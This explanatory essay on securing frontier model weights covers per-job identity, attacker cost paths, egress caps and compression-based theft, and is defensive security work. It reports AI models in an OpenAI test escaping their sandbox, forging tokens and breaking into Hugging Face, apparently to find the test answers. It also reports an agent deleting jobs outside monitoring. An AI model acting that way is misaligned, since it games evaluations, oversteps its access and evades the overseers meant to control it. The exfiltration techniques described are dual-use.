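How useful a fraction of the weights is to an attacker depends partly on how the laboratory split the model. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, erased individual layers of trained networks and measured how much retraining was needed to recover the original performance, as a fraction of the original training. They assumed that the attacker had everything else, including the training data. The difficulty of recovery depended more on the missing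 layer's type and position than on how many weights it contained. Their figures are upper bounds on the retraining needed, since faster methods may exist.

Martic and colleagues also expected, without testing it, that a model missing a slice of every layer would be easy to complete. Inference servers often split models this way, giving each machine a slice of every layer instead of a block of whole layers. The experiments used image classifiers and game-playing agents, and the attacker was missing only one part of the network rather than seven-eighths of it, so we can't use the results to estimate how useful one shard of a frontier model would be to an attacker. RAND warns that 25% of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. In the invented laboratory, two of the eight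 machines hold that share.

An attacker might also collect the shards one at a time. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, address this for models that many strangers train and run together, where a participant could leave and rejoin until they had held every part. Their method repeatedly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary between shards. If V is the last weight matrix before the boundary and U the first one after it, the system picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces

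V with VT, and U with T⁻¹U.

Replacing V with VT and U with T⁻¹U leaves their product unchanged, since VTT⁻¹U = VU, so the model gives the same answers. But a V copied before a change doesn't work with a U copied after it. On two small language models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output. Making a change every 30 seconds added 3% to response time and 10% to memory use. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched shards by further training needed at least 60% of the data required to train the model from scratch.

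The method works only if the attacker never holds all the shards at once. Long and colleagues can assume this because no participant in their setting controls more than a small fraction of the machines. In a laboratory whose eight processes share an image, one exploit could give the attacker all the shards at once.

If each of the eight machines had an independent 1% yearly chance of compromise, the chance of losing all eight in a year would be 0.01^8, or one in ten quadrillion. With the 2% chance of a flaw common to all of them, it is 2%. Running different software on each machine would help here, because the attacker needs all eight, but maintaining eight versions of an inference server is hardly practical. The processes also exchange data constantly, which gives an attacker on one machine a route to the next. The flaw that Oligo Security found was in code that handles this kind of exchange.

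Sharding is still worthwhile as protection against the compromise of a single machine. But if the laboratory shards just the inference server, the other four jobs still read the whole model, and the overall chance of exposure falls only from 6.8% to 5.9%.

### Signs that identity is finer on paper than in practice

All these estimates assume that the map matches the permissions jobs really have, but evidence from ordinary cloud software suggests that it often won't. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, analysed 789 open-source applications built from small functions on AWS. AWS lets developers give each function its own permissions, but 88.6% of the applications used one policy for all their functions, and only 6.6% relied on separate policies.

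By the study's estimate, about 41% of the permissions in separate policies were unnecessary, compared with 74% in shared policies. Some of that gap may exist because the developers who wrote separate policies were more careful. The analysis can also miss permissions that a function uses through outside libraries, which would make the excess look larger than it is. The percentages don't transfer directly to AI clusters, which the study didn't examine, but anyone who writes such policies can make the same mistake of granting unnecessary permissions.

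A shared service account is the first thing to look for. Avirneni notes that separate role mappings for each job become hard to manage and audit as their number grows, which tempts teams to reuse an account that already works. If the invented laboratory's fine-tuning run shared its account with 19 data-cleaning jobs, 24 jobs could read the frontier model instead of five, and the model's yearly chance of exposure would rise from 7% to 23%.

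Cloud platforms can create the same problem by default. *Double Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes an AI agent on Google's Vertex AI platform that ran under an identity Google had created for the whole project. The researchers used that identity to read all the project's storage. Google advised replacing it with a dedicated account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42's earlier *ModeLeak* describes how the team deployed a malicious model in a test project on the same platform and used its identity to copy the other models deployed there. Google has since fixed that flaw.

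Wildcards, which match many actions or resources at once, are easier to spot because they appear in the policy text. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found them in the resource definitions of 80% of the applications, and 45% had a rule that covered every resource in the account. A job with its own identity and such a rule can read the frontier checkpoint as easily as it could with the shared credential. A narrower pattern, such as every file whose name begins with "model", can also match checkpoints added after the rule was written.

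Debug jobs are often missing from the inventory because engineers start them in a hurry and expect to delete them soon. An engineer investigating a crash in the inference server may launch a second job under the server's identity, with extra tools and an open command line. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives full access to the weights. If the debug job is still running a month later, it is a sixth reader of the weights, and it is probably less protected than the other five.

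Copied checkpoints undermine the map the most, because permissions on the original file don't carry over to a copy. If a researcher saves the frontier checkpoint to a scratch folder that all 200 jobs can read, the yearly chance of exposure returns to 87%. RAND's SL2 allows untracked copies inside the company's network if the company either prevents copies that break its storage rules or regularly searches for them. SL3 limits the weights to a few centrally managed locations, and researchers cannot make further copies on their own.

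## Judging whether per-job identity raises the attacker's cost

The exposure estimates used a fixed chance of compromise for every job, but attackers choose their targets. An attacker who wants the frontier model will look for the easiest route to it, so the value of per-job identity depends on how hard the easiest remaining route is. Cost here covers money, skilled time, unreported software flaws and the risk of detection.

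### Reaching the right job

Many attackers can't choose where they get in. They scan the internet for unpatched systems, or publish a poisoned package and see who installs it. While the invented laboratory's 200 jobs shared a credential, any of them would do. With per-job identity, only five will. An attacker who compromised jobs one at a time in random order would need, on average,

(200 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1) = 33.5 jobs

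to reach one that can read the frontier model. Each wrong job takes effort and might set off an alarm.

Per-job identity adds much less work for an attacker who can target specific jobs. Someone who knows which software the inference server runs can attack that software and ignore the other 195 jobs. A poisoned package in the shared base image reaches all 200 jobs at once, so the attacker doesn't have to try them one by one.

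### Using a stolen credential from outside

An attacker who copies a credential out of a job can try it from their own machines without keeping control of the job. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The attacker broke into a public Marimo notebook, a tool for running Python code in a browser, and took two cloud credentials from its host. They replayed the credentials through 11 outside internet addresses, fetched another key from AWS's secrets store and copied a database, all in under an hour.

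A one-hour credential could have stayed valid throughout that attack. A rule that rejects requests from outside approved networks would have protected the weights more, because the replayed requests came from outside those networks.

Anthropic uses both kinds of control. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable protections for model weights. One makes privileged cloud identities re-authenticate every hour. Another, called network source policies, blocks operations on sensitive resources requested from outside approved locations, even when the credential is valid. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the hourly rule covers jobs as well as staff.

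The published list seems not to have changed since. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports ten controls in the later edition, including hourly re-authentication and network source policies. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six, so outsiders can't tell whether either of the two named here has known gaps.

### Intrusions through one broad credential

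During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Nobody has reported that they took frontier weights, but the incident is one of the best-documented examples of how an intrusion spreads through credentials.

Part of the incident began with a credential that many research workloads shared by design, according to OpenAI's technical report. They used it for JFrog's Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. In late June, models under test combined the credential with a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and gained administrator access to the service.

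Credentials also helped the models spread inside Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the models combined user credentials exposed on the internet with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster and start a privileged job in another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intruder's progress once it could run code. It recommends the familiar remedies of least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities.

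Credentials that belong to people can give an attacker just as much access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who in one case went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud in about three hours. They also used working credentials to copy all the secrets in a cluster and to create new credentials that would keep their access after the victim replaced the stolen ones. After that, a short lifetime on the first credential would not have kept them out.

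### Wrong turns leave evidence

With per-job identity, an intruder who compromises a job without access to the weights must move to one that has it, and moving creates events that a defender can notice. If the invented laboratory's dashboard job requests the frontier checkpoint, the storage service denies the request and logs the job's name. Such a request has almost no innocent explanation. Under the shared credential, the same request would have succeeded and looked like every other read. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for AI agents on clusters, recommends separate identities partly because they let the cloud provider's audit records attribute each action to one agent.

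The Hugging Face intruder took about 17,600 actions over five calendar days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Of these, 7,677 (44%) fell on the day the intruder spent moving through clusters and networks. The intrusion still ran to completion, so even this much activity did not lead to a prompt response.

OpenAI's alerts had mixed results. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 19, another alert flagged unusual identity-related requests associated with particular roles, and within a day OpenAI had linked its models to the break-in. That is good evidence that identity records help investigators, but the alert came six days after the intrusion ended.

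Records also have to cover the job in question. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent was running outside Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone.

### The cheapest path

An attacker needs only one route to work, so the cost of stealing the model is the cost of the cheapest route. The table gives invented costs for the laboratory, in units where compromising an ordinary job costs 1. A node is one machine in the cluster, and the identity issuer is the server that signs every job's credential.

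| Route to the frontier weights | Shared credential | Per-job identity | Finer identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any job, using the shared credential | 1 | Closed | Closed |
| A software package that a weight-reading job loads | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The weight-reading job itself | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A minor job (1), then its node or the identity issuer (5 or more) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| **Cheapest route** | **1** | **3** | **3** |

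Per-job identity triples the attacker's cost, from 1 to 3, because it closes the route that cost 1. Even if finer identity, such as a separate name for every copy of the inference server, raised the cost of the last route from 6 to 8, the total would stay at 3 because the attacker would use the package.

The laboratory would gain more from better control of its software packages. Raising the cost of that route from 3 to 5 would raise the attacker's total to 4, because attacking the weight-reading job directly would then cost the least. Finer identity would raise the total only once both of those routes cost more than 6. If poor isolation let an attacker take over a node for 1 unit instead of 5, the last route would cost 2, and per-job identity would have raised the total only from 1 to 2.

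On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the flawed parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests models could make to it. Testing resumed on July 7. Starting on July 8, models exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet. Removing the shared credential was still right, but the models were able to find and exploit another route.

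The minimum applies only to attackers who know which route takes the least effort. Real attackers also spend effort on failed attempts, and per-job identity adds to this extra effort by creating more dead ends. AI agents reduce it. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed. It also quotes Hugging Face as saying that such agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. An attacker who can tolerate thousands of failures will need little more than the minimum effort.

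### Control of a node or the identity issuer

The last route in the table costs the most, but it defeats the separation between jobs altogether.

A SPIRE agent attests to the identity of every job on its machine, and *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that the interface through which jobs collect their credentials has no authentication, by design. An attacker with full control of the machine can change what the operating system reports to the agent, making their own program look like a registered job. They may not need to, because they can read the memory of every job on the machine, including any loaded weights.

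How well per-job identity protects the weights after an attacker takes over a machine depends on where the laboratory runs its jobs. Each agent receives only its own machine's entries. If the five weight-reading jobs run on machines reserved for them, and their entries name only those machines, an attacker who takes over the dashboard job's machine gets no identity that can read the frontier model. If the scheduler may place any job on any machine, the entries must cover every machine, and taking over one could be enough to get such an identity. Attackers do take over machines. OpenAI reports that the models gained full control of at least one production node at Hugging Face.

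Control of the issuer is worse, because anyone who holds a cluster-wide issuer's signing key can produce a valid credential for any job, including the inference server, and the storage service can't detect the forgery. Short credential lifetimes don't help, because the attacker can sign a new credential whenever one expires. The OpenAI incident included a smaller version of this attack, with a key that covered only one service. Models running code inside Artifactory read the service's signing key and used it to forge an administrator token, which OpenAI says Artifactory accepted.

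A natural response is to split the cluster among several issuers, but this does less than it seems to. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) writes the expected damage from compromised issuers as

p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … ,

where p is the chance that an issuer is compromised and W is the total value of the jobs that rely on it. If every issuer has the same p, the sum is p times the value of all the jobs, however the company divides them. Splitting reduces the worst single loss, and it reduces the expected loss only if the more valuable jobs get a safer issuer.

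Suppose the laboratory's single issuer has a 1% yearly chance of compromise, and the laboratory replaces it with two issuers that each have the same chance. If all five weight-reading jobs rely on one of them, the yearly chance that a compromised issuer exposes the frontier model's weights is still 1%. If the jobs are spread across both, that chance rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, because compromising either issuer is enough. The laboratory should therefore put all five jobs under one issuer and protect that issuer more heavily than the other.

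Hardware could make this route harder. *C8s* (2026) describes a cluster design that gives credentials and model keys only to jobs whose hardware supplies valid evidence of what they are running. According to its analysis, an attacker who captures the cluster's management software could disrupt jobs but could not obtain their credentials or read their data. The easier routes in the table would remain, because a job that reads the weights would still pass the check if one of its approved libraries were poisoned.

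### AI-assisted discovery of software flaws

Most of the costs in the table depend on how hard it is to find a usable software flaw, and in 2026 AI made that easier for attackers. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One workflow aimed at network appliances produced more than a dozen possible unreported flaws in a month. The group's main project found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own test lab. A small team that includes students may now be able to hold several unreported flaws at a time, which RAND in 2024 expected of capable attackers.

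AI also weakens the argument from detection. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, who used to slow an attacker down each time they published a new detection rule.

Defenders have the same tools, and once they fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on updated systems. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for one Artifactory update credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. OpenAI has used its models to look for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure and is working towards continuous automated attacks on its own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company uses its models to probe the isolated environments where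 training and evaluation run. Hugging Face says AI did much of the work of detecting and analysing the July intrusion.

Attackers who use AI can also fail. One financially motivated criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, none worked. The attacker wanted to use the model rather than copy its weights, so this is only indirect evidence about weight theft.

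If AI halved the cost of every step against the laboratory that depends on finding a software flaw, the cost of compromising an ordinary job would fall from 1 to 0.5, a weight-reading job from 4 to 2, and the node or issuer step from 5 to 2.5. The last route would then cost 3. The poisoned package would stay at 3, assuming the attacker publishes it through a stolen account rather than a software flaw.

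| | Shared credential | Per-job identity |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route before | 1 | 3 |
| Cheapest route after | 0.5 | 2 |

Per-job identity now multiplies the attacker's cost by four instead of three, so its relative value has risen slightly. But an attacker with 2 units to spend can now carry out the theft, which was not possible before. The laboratory can raise the costs again by finding and fixing flaws in its own inference software before attackers find them. It is unclear from public evidence whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer for a particular laboratory probably depends on how quickly it installs fixes.

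AI is a clearer threat when per-job identity separates jobs less in practice than on paper. OpenAI warns that groups of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment. A forgotten wildcard or an old debug job might once have gone unnoticed for months, but if an agent can test every permission a job has, the laboratory should expect it to find the mistake.

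### Identity as a basis for other controls

The cheapest-path calculation understates the value of per-job identity because it treats identity as a standalone control. Several stronger controls depend on identity to tell one job from another.

- **Egress limits.** A laboratory can set different limits for the inference server and the training run only if it can tell their traffic apart.
- **Key release.** A service that hands over decryption keys has to decide which job may have which key.
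- **Revocation.** If the dashboard job is compromised, the laboratory can cancel that job's credential. Cancelling a shared one would cut off all 200 jobs, which gives staff a reason to hesitate. For a weight-reading job, the laboratory would also have to stop the job itself, because it already holds the weights.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for restricting AI agents, builds on workload identity with a broker that issues credentials for one approved action at a time.

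Unlike finer identity, these controls can raise the total for every route, because all the routes in the table end with 2 terabytes leaving the cluster. If an egress limit adds 4 units to that last step, the lowest total rises from 3 to 7.

I would not credit all of that gain to identity, however.

A laboratory can impose some egress limits without identifying individual jobs. Anthropic, for example, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The hypothetical laboratory could move its five jobs that read weights to a separate network and limit all traffic leaving it. Per-job identity becomes necessary when jobs on the same network need different exceptions, and more useful as the number of such jobs grows.

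If the egress limit, the key service and the storage policy all rely on the same identity issuer, an attacker who captures the issuer can defeat all three. OpenAI designed its new research architecture on the assumption that a workload or a node may be compromised. It applies one set of network controls around the isolated environment and an independent set at the cluster level, with further measures to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. The invented laboratory could similarly give each job its own egress limit and add a cap on the cluster's total outbound traffic that doesn't depend on job identity.

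### Which attackers face a higher cost

Per-job identity helps most against opportunists, roughly the attackers at SL1 and SL2. They compromise whatever job they happen to reach, and 195 of the laboratory's 200 jobs no longer give access to the frontier model. Many of these attackers will steal something else or move on to an easier victim.

Criminal groups at SL3 face a real but smaller increase, like the rise from 1 to 3 in the example. They can target the packages that weight-reading jobs load, as the 2026 attacks on machine-learning software showed, and AI is making the other routes easier.

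How much per-job identity hinders an insider depends on which job they work on. It stops an engineer who maintains the dashboard from reading the frontier model, which the shared credential allowed. It barely hinders an engineer who maintains the inference server, because their code already runs with permission to read the model.

The leading state groups at SL4 and SL5 can probably carry out every attack in the table, including those on the node and the issuer. Against them, per-job identity is useful mainly for the records it creates and the other controls it supports. Anthropic excludes state attackers who use novel chains of unknown flaws from the scope of its current protections, so its hourly re-authentication and network source policies are not evidence of protection at this level.

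It is fairly clear which direction these effects run, but not how large they are. The costs in the example are invented, and none of the incident reports compares the same attack on the same cluster with and without per-job identity. For example, 17,600 actions were counted at Hugging Face, but we don't know how many more the intruder would have needed if each service had held a narrow credential. A laboratory could measure the difference by having the same testers attack two copies of a cluster, one with a shared credential and one with per-job identity, each holding a dummy checkpoint. The useful measurements would be the time to reach the checkpoint, the number of jobs compromised on the way, and how long defenders took to stop the attack after the first alert.

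## Setting limits on outbound data

No matter which job an attacker takes over, they must still copy the weights out of the cluster to steal them. An egress limit can therefore stop a theft even after compromised code has read the weights. A destination limit restricts which network addresses a job may contact and which storage locations it may write to. A rate limit restricts how much data may leave in a given time.

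### Limiting where a job may send data

A laboratory usually limits destinations by listing a few permitted addresses and blocking everything else. In the hypothetical laboratory, the training run needs to reach only the checkpoint store and a service that collects performance figures, both inside the cluster. The inference server also needs to reach the gateway that passes answers to customers. If a poisoned library in either job tries to contact the attacker's server directly, the connection fails.

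If the laboratory keeps its data with a cloud provider, it has to restrict which storage accounts or folders a job can write to, as well as which network addresses the job can reach. Many customers of one provider reach their storage through the same addresses, so a job could otherwise write the weights to an attacker's account at that provider and still comply with the network rule. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a control of this kind, which uses the cloud provider's policy system to stop weights from being written outside the company's security perimeter.

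Per-job identity lets each job have its own list of allowed destinations, so compromised code in the inference server can't use the entries that let data-cleaning jobs contact public websites.

A permitted destination can also forward data to other systems. OpenAI's models reached the internet in July through one such destination, the package service Artifactory. The laboratory has to find out where each system on the list can send data.

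### Why the size of the weights helps

Some jobs have to send data to outsiders. An inference server, for example, sends answers to customers, and an attacker can be a customer. A rate limit still helps because the laboratory's checkpoint is so large. A typical 32-byte encryption key could leave in a single short message, but the checkpoint is about 60 billion times larger.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Greenblatt, takes this idea to its extreme by proposing a cap on total upload from the inference servers. The cap would be high enough to serve customers as usual but too low for an attacker who fully controls the servers to get the weights out. Even if the cap can't be set that low, it would still hinder the attacker, who would have to take over a large share of the upload capacity.

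The time a theft takes is

time to copy = weight size ÷ (compression factor × usable outbound rate).

The compression factor is how many times smaller the attacker can make the weights before sending them. The usable rate is the part of the outbound capacity that the attacker can fill. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so sending an uncompressed copy at 10 gigabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table adds slower rates and an illustrative sixteen-fold compression.

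| Usable outbound rate | Uncompressed | Compressed sixteen-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 11.6 days |

### Comparing copying time with response time

A copying time of 28 hours is long only if the laboratory would notice and stop the theft sooner. The highest safe rate is therefore

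weight size ÷ (compression factor × time to detect and stop the theft).

Detection usually takes much longer than shutdown. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them query Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was restricted at the time. They could reach that model for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors did not access any weights, but both durations are useful for testing how much data a cap would let out.

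At 10 Mbit/s, an attacker would send 6.75 gigabytes in 90 minutes, about 0.3% of the checkpoint. Two weeks would be long enough to send 1.5 terabytes, or 12 copies of the checkpoint if each were compressed sixteen-fold to 125 gigabytes. To prevent the attacker from sending even one compressed copy in that time, the laboratory would need a cap of about 0.8 Mbit/s.

The alternative is faster detection, which a rate limit makes easier. Once normal traffic has a known maximum rate, a job that sends at that rate all night stands out.

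### How far an attacker can compress the weights

AI companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but rarely by more than a factor of four, because the compressed model has to stay fast and accurate. A thief can accept a model that needs repair, and Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further this lets the thief compress it.

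The method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared codebook. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, one to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and repairs the model with further training.

They tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They measured quality partly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25. The last column below applies the measured compression to the invented laboratory's 2 terabytes, assuming it stores each weight in 16 bits.

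| Model | Bits per weight | Compression factor | MMLU score | 2 TB at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | 18.5 days |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 56 hours |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 32 hours |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 16 hours |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | 18.5 days |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 84 hours |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 63 hours |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 42 hours |

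The paper calls the 1.15-bit result sixteen-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 gives just under fourteen-fold. At that level, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. A standard method for running compressed models scored no better than guessing at the same size. Randomly chosen weights given the same repair training also scored at chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

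MMLU scores probably understate the damage. The smaller model's average prediction error on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it was about 50% more uncertain about each next token.

The repair takes much less training than building a model from scratch. For the smaller model, it used 1 billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the original training.

It is less clear how well the method works on large models. The 7-billion-weight model lost 22 points at 1.52 bits, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got. Brown and colleagues expect larger models to compress better. They shrank Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bits per weight with little numerical error, but did not test whether the compressed model still worked. If a frontier model still worked after that 160-fold compression, the laboratory's 18.5 days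 would fall to 2.8 hours.

How much the file can shrink also depends on the weights' starting precision. If the laboratory's 2 terabytes held four trillion weights at 4 bits each, compressing them to 1.15 bits would shrink the file only 3.5-fold, and the copy would take 5.3 days. A sixteen-fold reduction would require 0.25 bits per weight, well below anything the study showed to work. Further compression is therefore less of a risk for a laboratory that already stores its weights at low precision, though its file is also smaller to begin with.

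### Estimated theft times from a public service

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take when the attacker can send data only inside a model's normal answers. In their scenario, the attacker already controls the inference server. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts the attacker has created. Their formula divides the compressed size of the weights by

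output per user per day × attacker's accounts × share of the output that can hide data.

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each and a service with 100 million daily users. At most 200,000 of those accounts belong to the attacker, and at most a tenth of the output carries hidden data. Compression is 32-fold, slightly beyond the strongest level they tested on Qwen2-1.5B. Putting the upper limits into the formula gives these times:

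| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output matters more than the compression. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold, compared with 32-fold for compression.

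The study assumes that the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, in which case the compressed text-only theft succeeds 83% of the time. If the daily chance were 5%, the text-only theft would almost certainly fail, but the theft through text and images would still succeed 83% of the time. The study also assumes that sending data faster does not make detection more likely, which favours the attacker. It also leaves out the computing work of compressing the weights on the hijacked servers, which the defender might notice, although the attacker could do that work in small pieces.

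### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of altering the weights. The first was to train the model so that its weights are harder to compress. This made compression only 3–10% harder, which would lengthen the laboratory's 32 hours to about 35 at most.

Another defence, similar to the method Long and colleagues developed for sharded models, repeatedly transforms the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can undo much of the transformation with a standard matrix calculation, and they made a stolen layer usable again after only tens of training steps. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the transformation may still slow an attacker.

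They recommend the third defence, a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy of the weights existed. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second on one NVIDIA A100 processor, and the mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark helps only after a theft, so it can't replace a cap, but it works well with per-job identity. The laboratory could give each of its five weight-reading jobs a differently marked copy, so that the watermark in a stolen copy would identify the job it came from.

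### Setting a cap

The invented laboratory could set a cap for its inference server in five steps. The figures are illustrative except for the estimate of 10 pages of text per user per day, which comes from Brown and colleagues.

1. **Measure legitimate output.** The server has 1.5 million daily users, who each receive 240,000 bits of text. That averages 4.2 Mbit/s, and the busiest hour reaches twice that, or 8.3 Mbit/s.
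2. **Remove unnecessary traffic.** The server also sends debugging logs to an outside analysis company at 40 Mbit/s. The laboratory moves the analysis inside the cluster. Otherwise the logs would have forced the cap up to nearly 60 Mbit/s.
3. **Choose a margin.** Adding 20% to the peak gives a cap of 10 Mbit/s.
4. **Calculate the copying time.** At fourteen-fold compression, an attacker who could fill the whole cap would need 32 hours. If the laboratory can't reliably detect and stop a theft within that time, it has to go back to the second step or improve its monitoring.
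5. **Enforce the cap outside the job's reach,** and test it by trying to send out a dummy checkpoint.

The laboratory should also limit the total volume sent each day. A rate cap set for the busiest hour leaves much of the capacity idle at other times, and an attacker can use it without slowing down any customer. At 10 Mbit/s the connection can carry 108 gigabytes a day, but customers use only 45, so the attacker can send 63. A checkpoint compressed fourteen-fold is about 144 gigabytes and could be stolen in 55 hours. If the laboratory also caps the daily total at 54 gigabytes, the attacker can send only 9 gigabytes a day and needs 16 days. The attacker could go faster by crowding out legitimate answers, but customers would complain.

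Per-job identity lets a laboratory give the training run its own cap on outbound data, instead of setting a single cap high enough for the busiest job. If the run sends only performance figures out of the cluster, at 10 kilobits per second, the laboratory could cap it at 20 kilobits per second. Copying the weights out at that rate would take nearly two years, even with fourteen-fold compression.

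If the laboratory's users also received an image and half an hour of voice each day, total output would rise about a thousand-fold, to an average of 4.2 Gbit/s. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that add other media and limiting the data that passes between them. If the frontier model sends only text to a separate speech server, the job that holds the frontier weights can keep its 10 Mbit/s cap. Separation helps less if the frontier model generates the audio itself.

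### Where to enforce the limit

A limit is only as strong as the system that enforces it, and the choice involves a trade-off between strength and precision.

| Place of enforcement | Who could remove the limit | Can it treat jobs differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the job's own machine | An attacker who controls the machine | Yes |
| A network gateway or switch | An attacker who controls the network's management system, or an administrator by mistake | Yes, if it can tell which job sent the traffic |
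| A physical link with a fixed maximum rate | Someone with access to the hardware | No, it limits everything on the link |

Limiting outbound data with software on the machine is the cheapest option, and it stops compromised code that has only the job's own permissions. It fails once the attacker controls the machine, as happened on at least one machine at Hugging Face.

A data limit enforced at a gateway still holds when a machine behind it is compromised. OpenAI moved in this direction after that incident. According to SecurityWeek, it redrew its network boundaries so that one compromised workload can't by itself open a path to the internet or to internal networks.

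A gateway still has to be configured correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during evaluations. The models could reach the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured, so the boundary failed without being attacked.

A gateway also has to identify the job sending data, because ordinary network traffic carries an address rather than a workload identity. The gateway can require each job to present its certificate when opening a connection, or the scheduler can reserve an address for each job. Either method can fail if an attacker takes over the machine and uses a neighbouring job's certificate or address. If the five weight-reading jobs run on machines reserved for them, the laboratory can apply the cap to those machines' network ports, so that it holds whichever certificate or address the attacker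 uses.

Physical enforcement relies least on software. If the hardware limits a link to 10 Mbit/s, no code running on either side can raise that limit. However, the laboratory can't raise it during a busy week either without changing equipment. It could combine per-job caps at a gateway with a physical cap on the total. The physical cap doesn't depend on identity, so it would still work if the identity issuer were lost.

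These limits don't stop a person from carrying a drive out of the building. Brown and colleagues exclude that case from their study, and a laboratory has to deal with it through physical security.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic has published more than most developers about its use of such limits. Its egress bandwidth controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights. In May 2025 the company described these controls as preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. It expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also reported that setting limits had already helped by forcing it to find out how data left its internal systems.

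Anthropic's February 2026 report lists limits on outbound data first among its notable protections for model weights. It says they make a large theft slower and easier to detect, but not that they prevent one. The August edition lists them again. Neither the 2025 document nor the February report gives the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic for still excluding state attackers from the scope of its weight security in August 2026, when it held a stronger unreleased model. Anthropic expects securing its weights to get harder. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security is uneven, and each new site has its own outbound connections to limit.

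In 2025 Anthropic described the bandwidth controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. Its safety roadmap shows that the move to such networks is uncertain. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under those conditions, mostly to measure the lost productivity, and had postponed the matching physical security. It plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

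### The SL5 Standard's exfiltration rule

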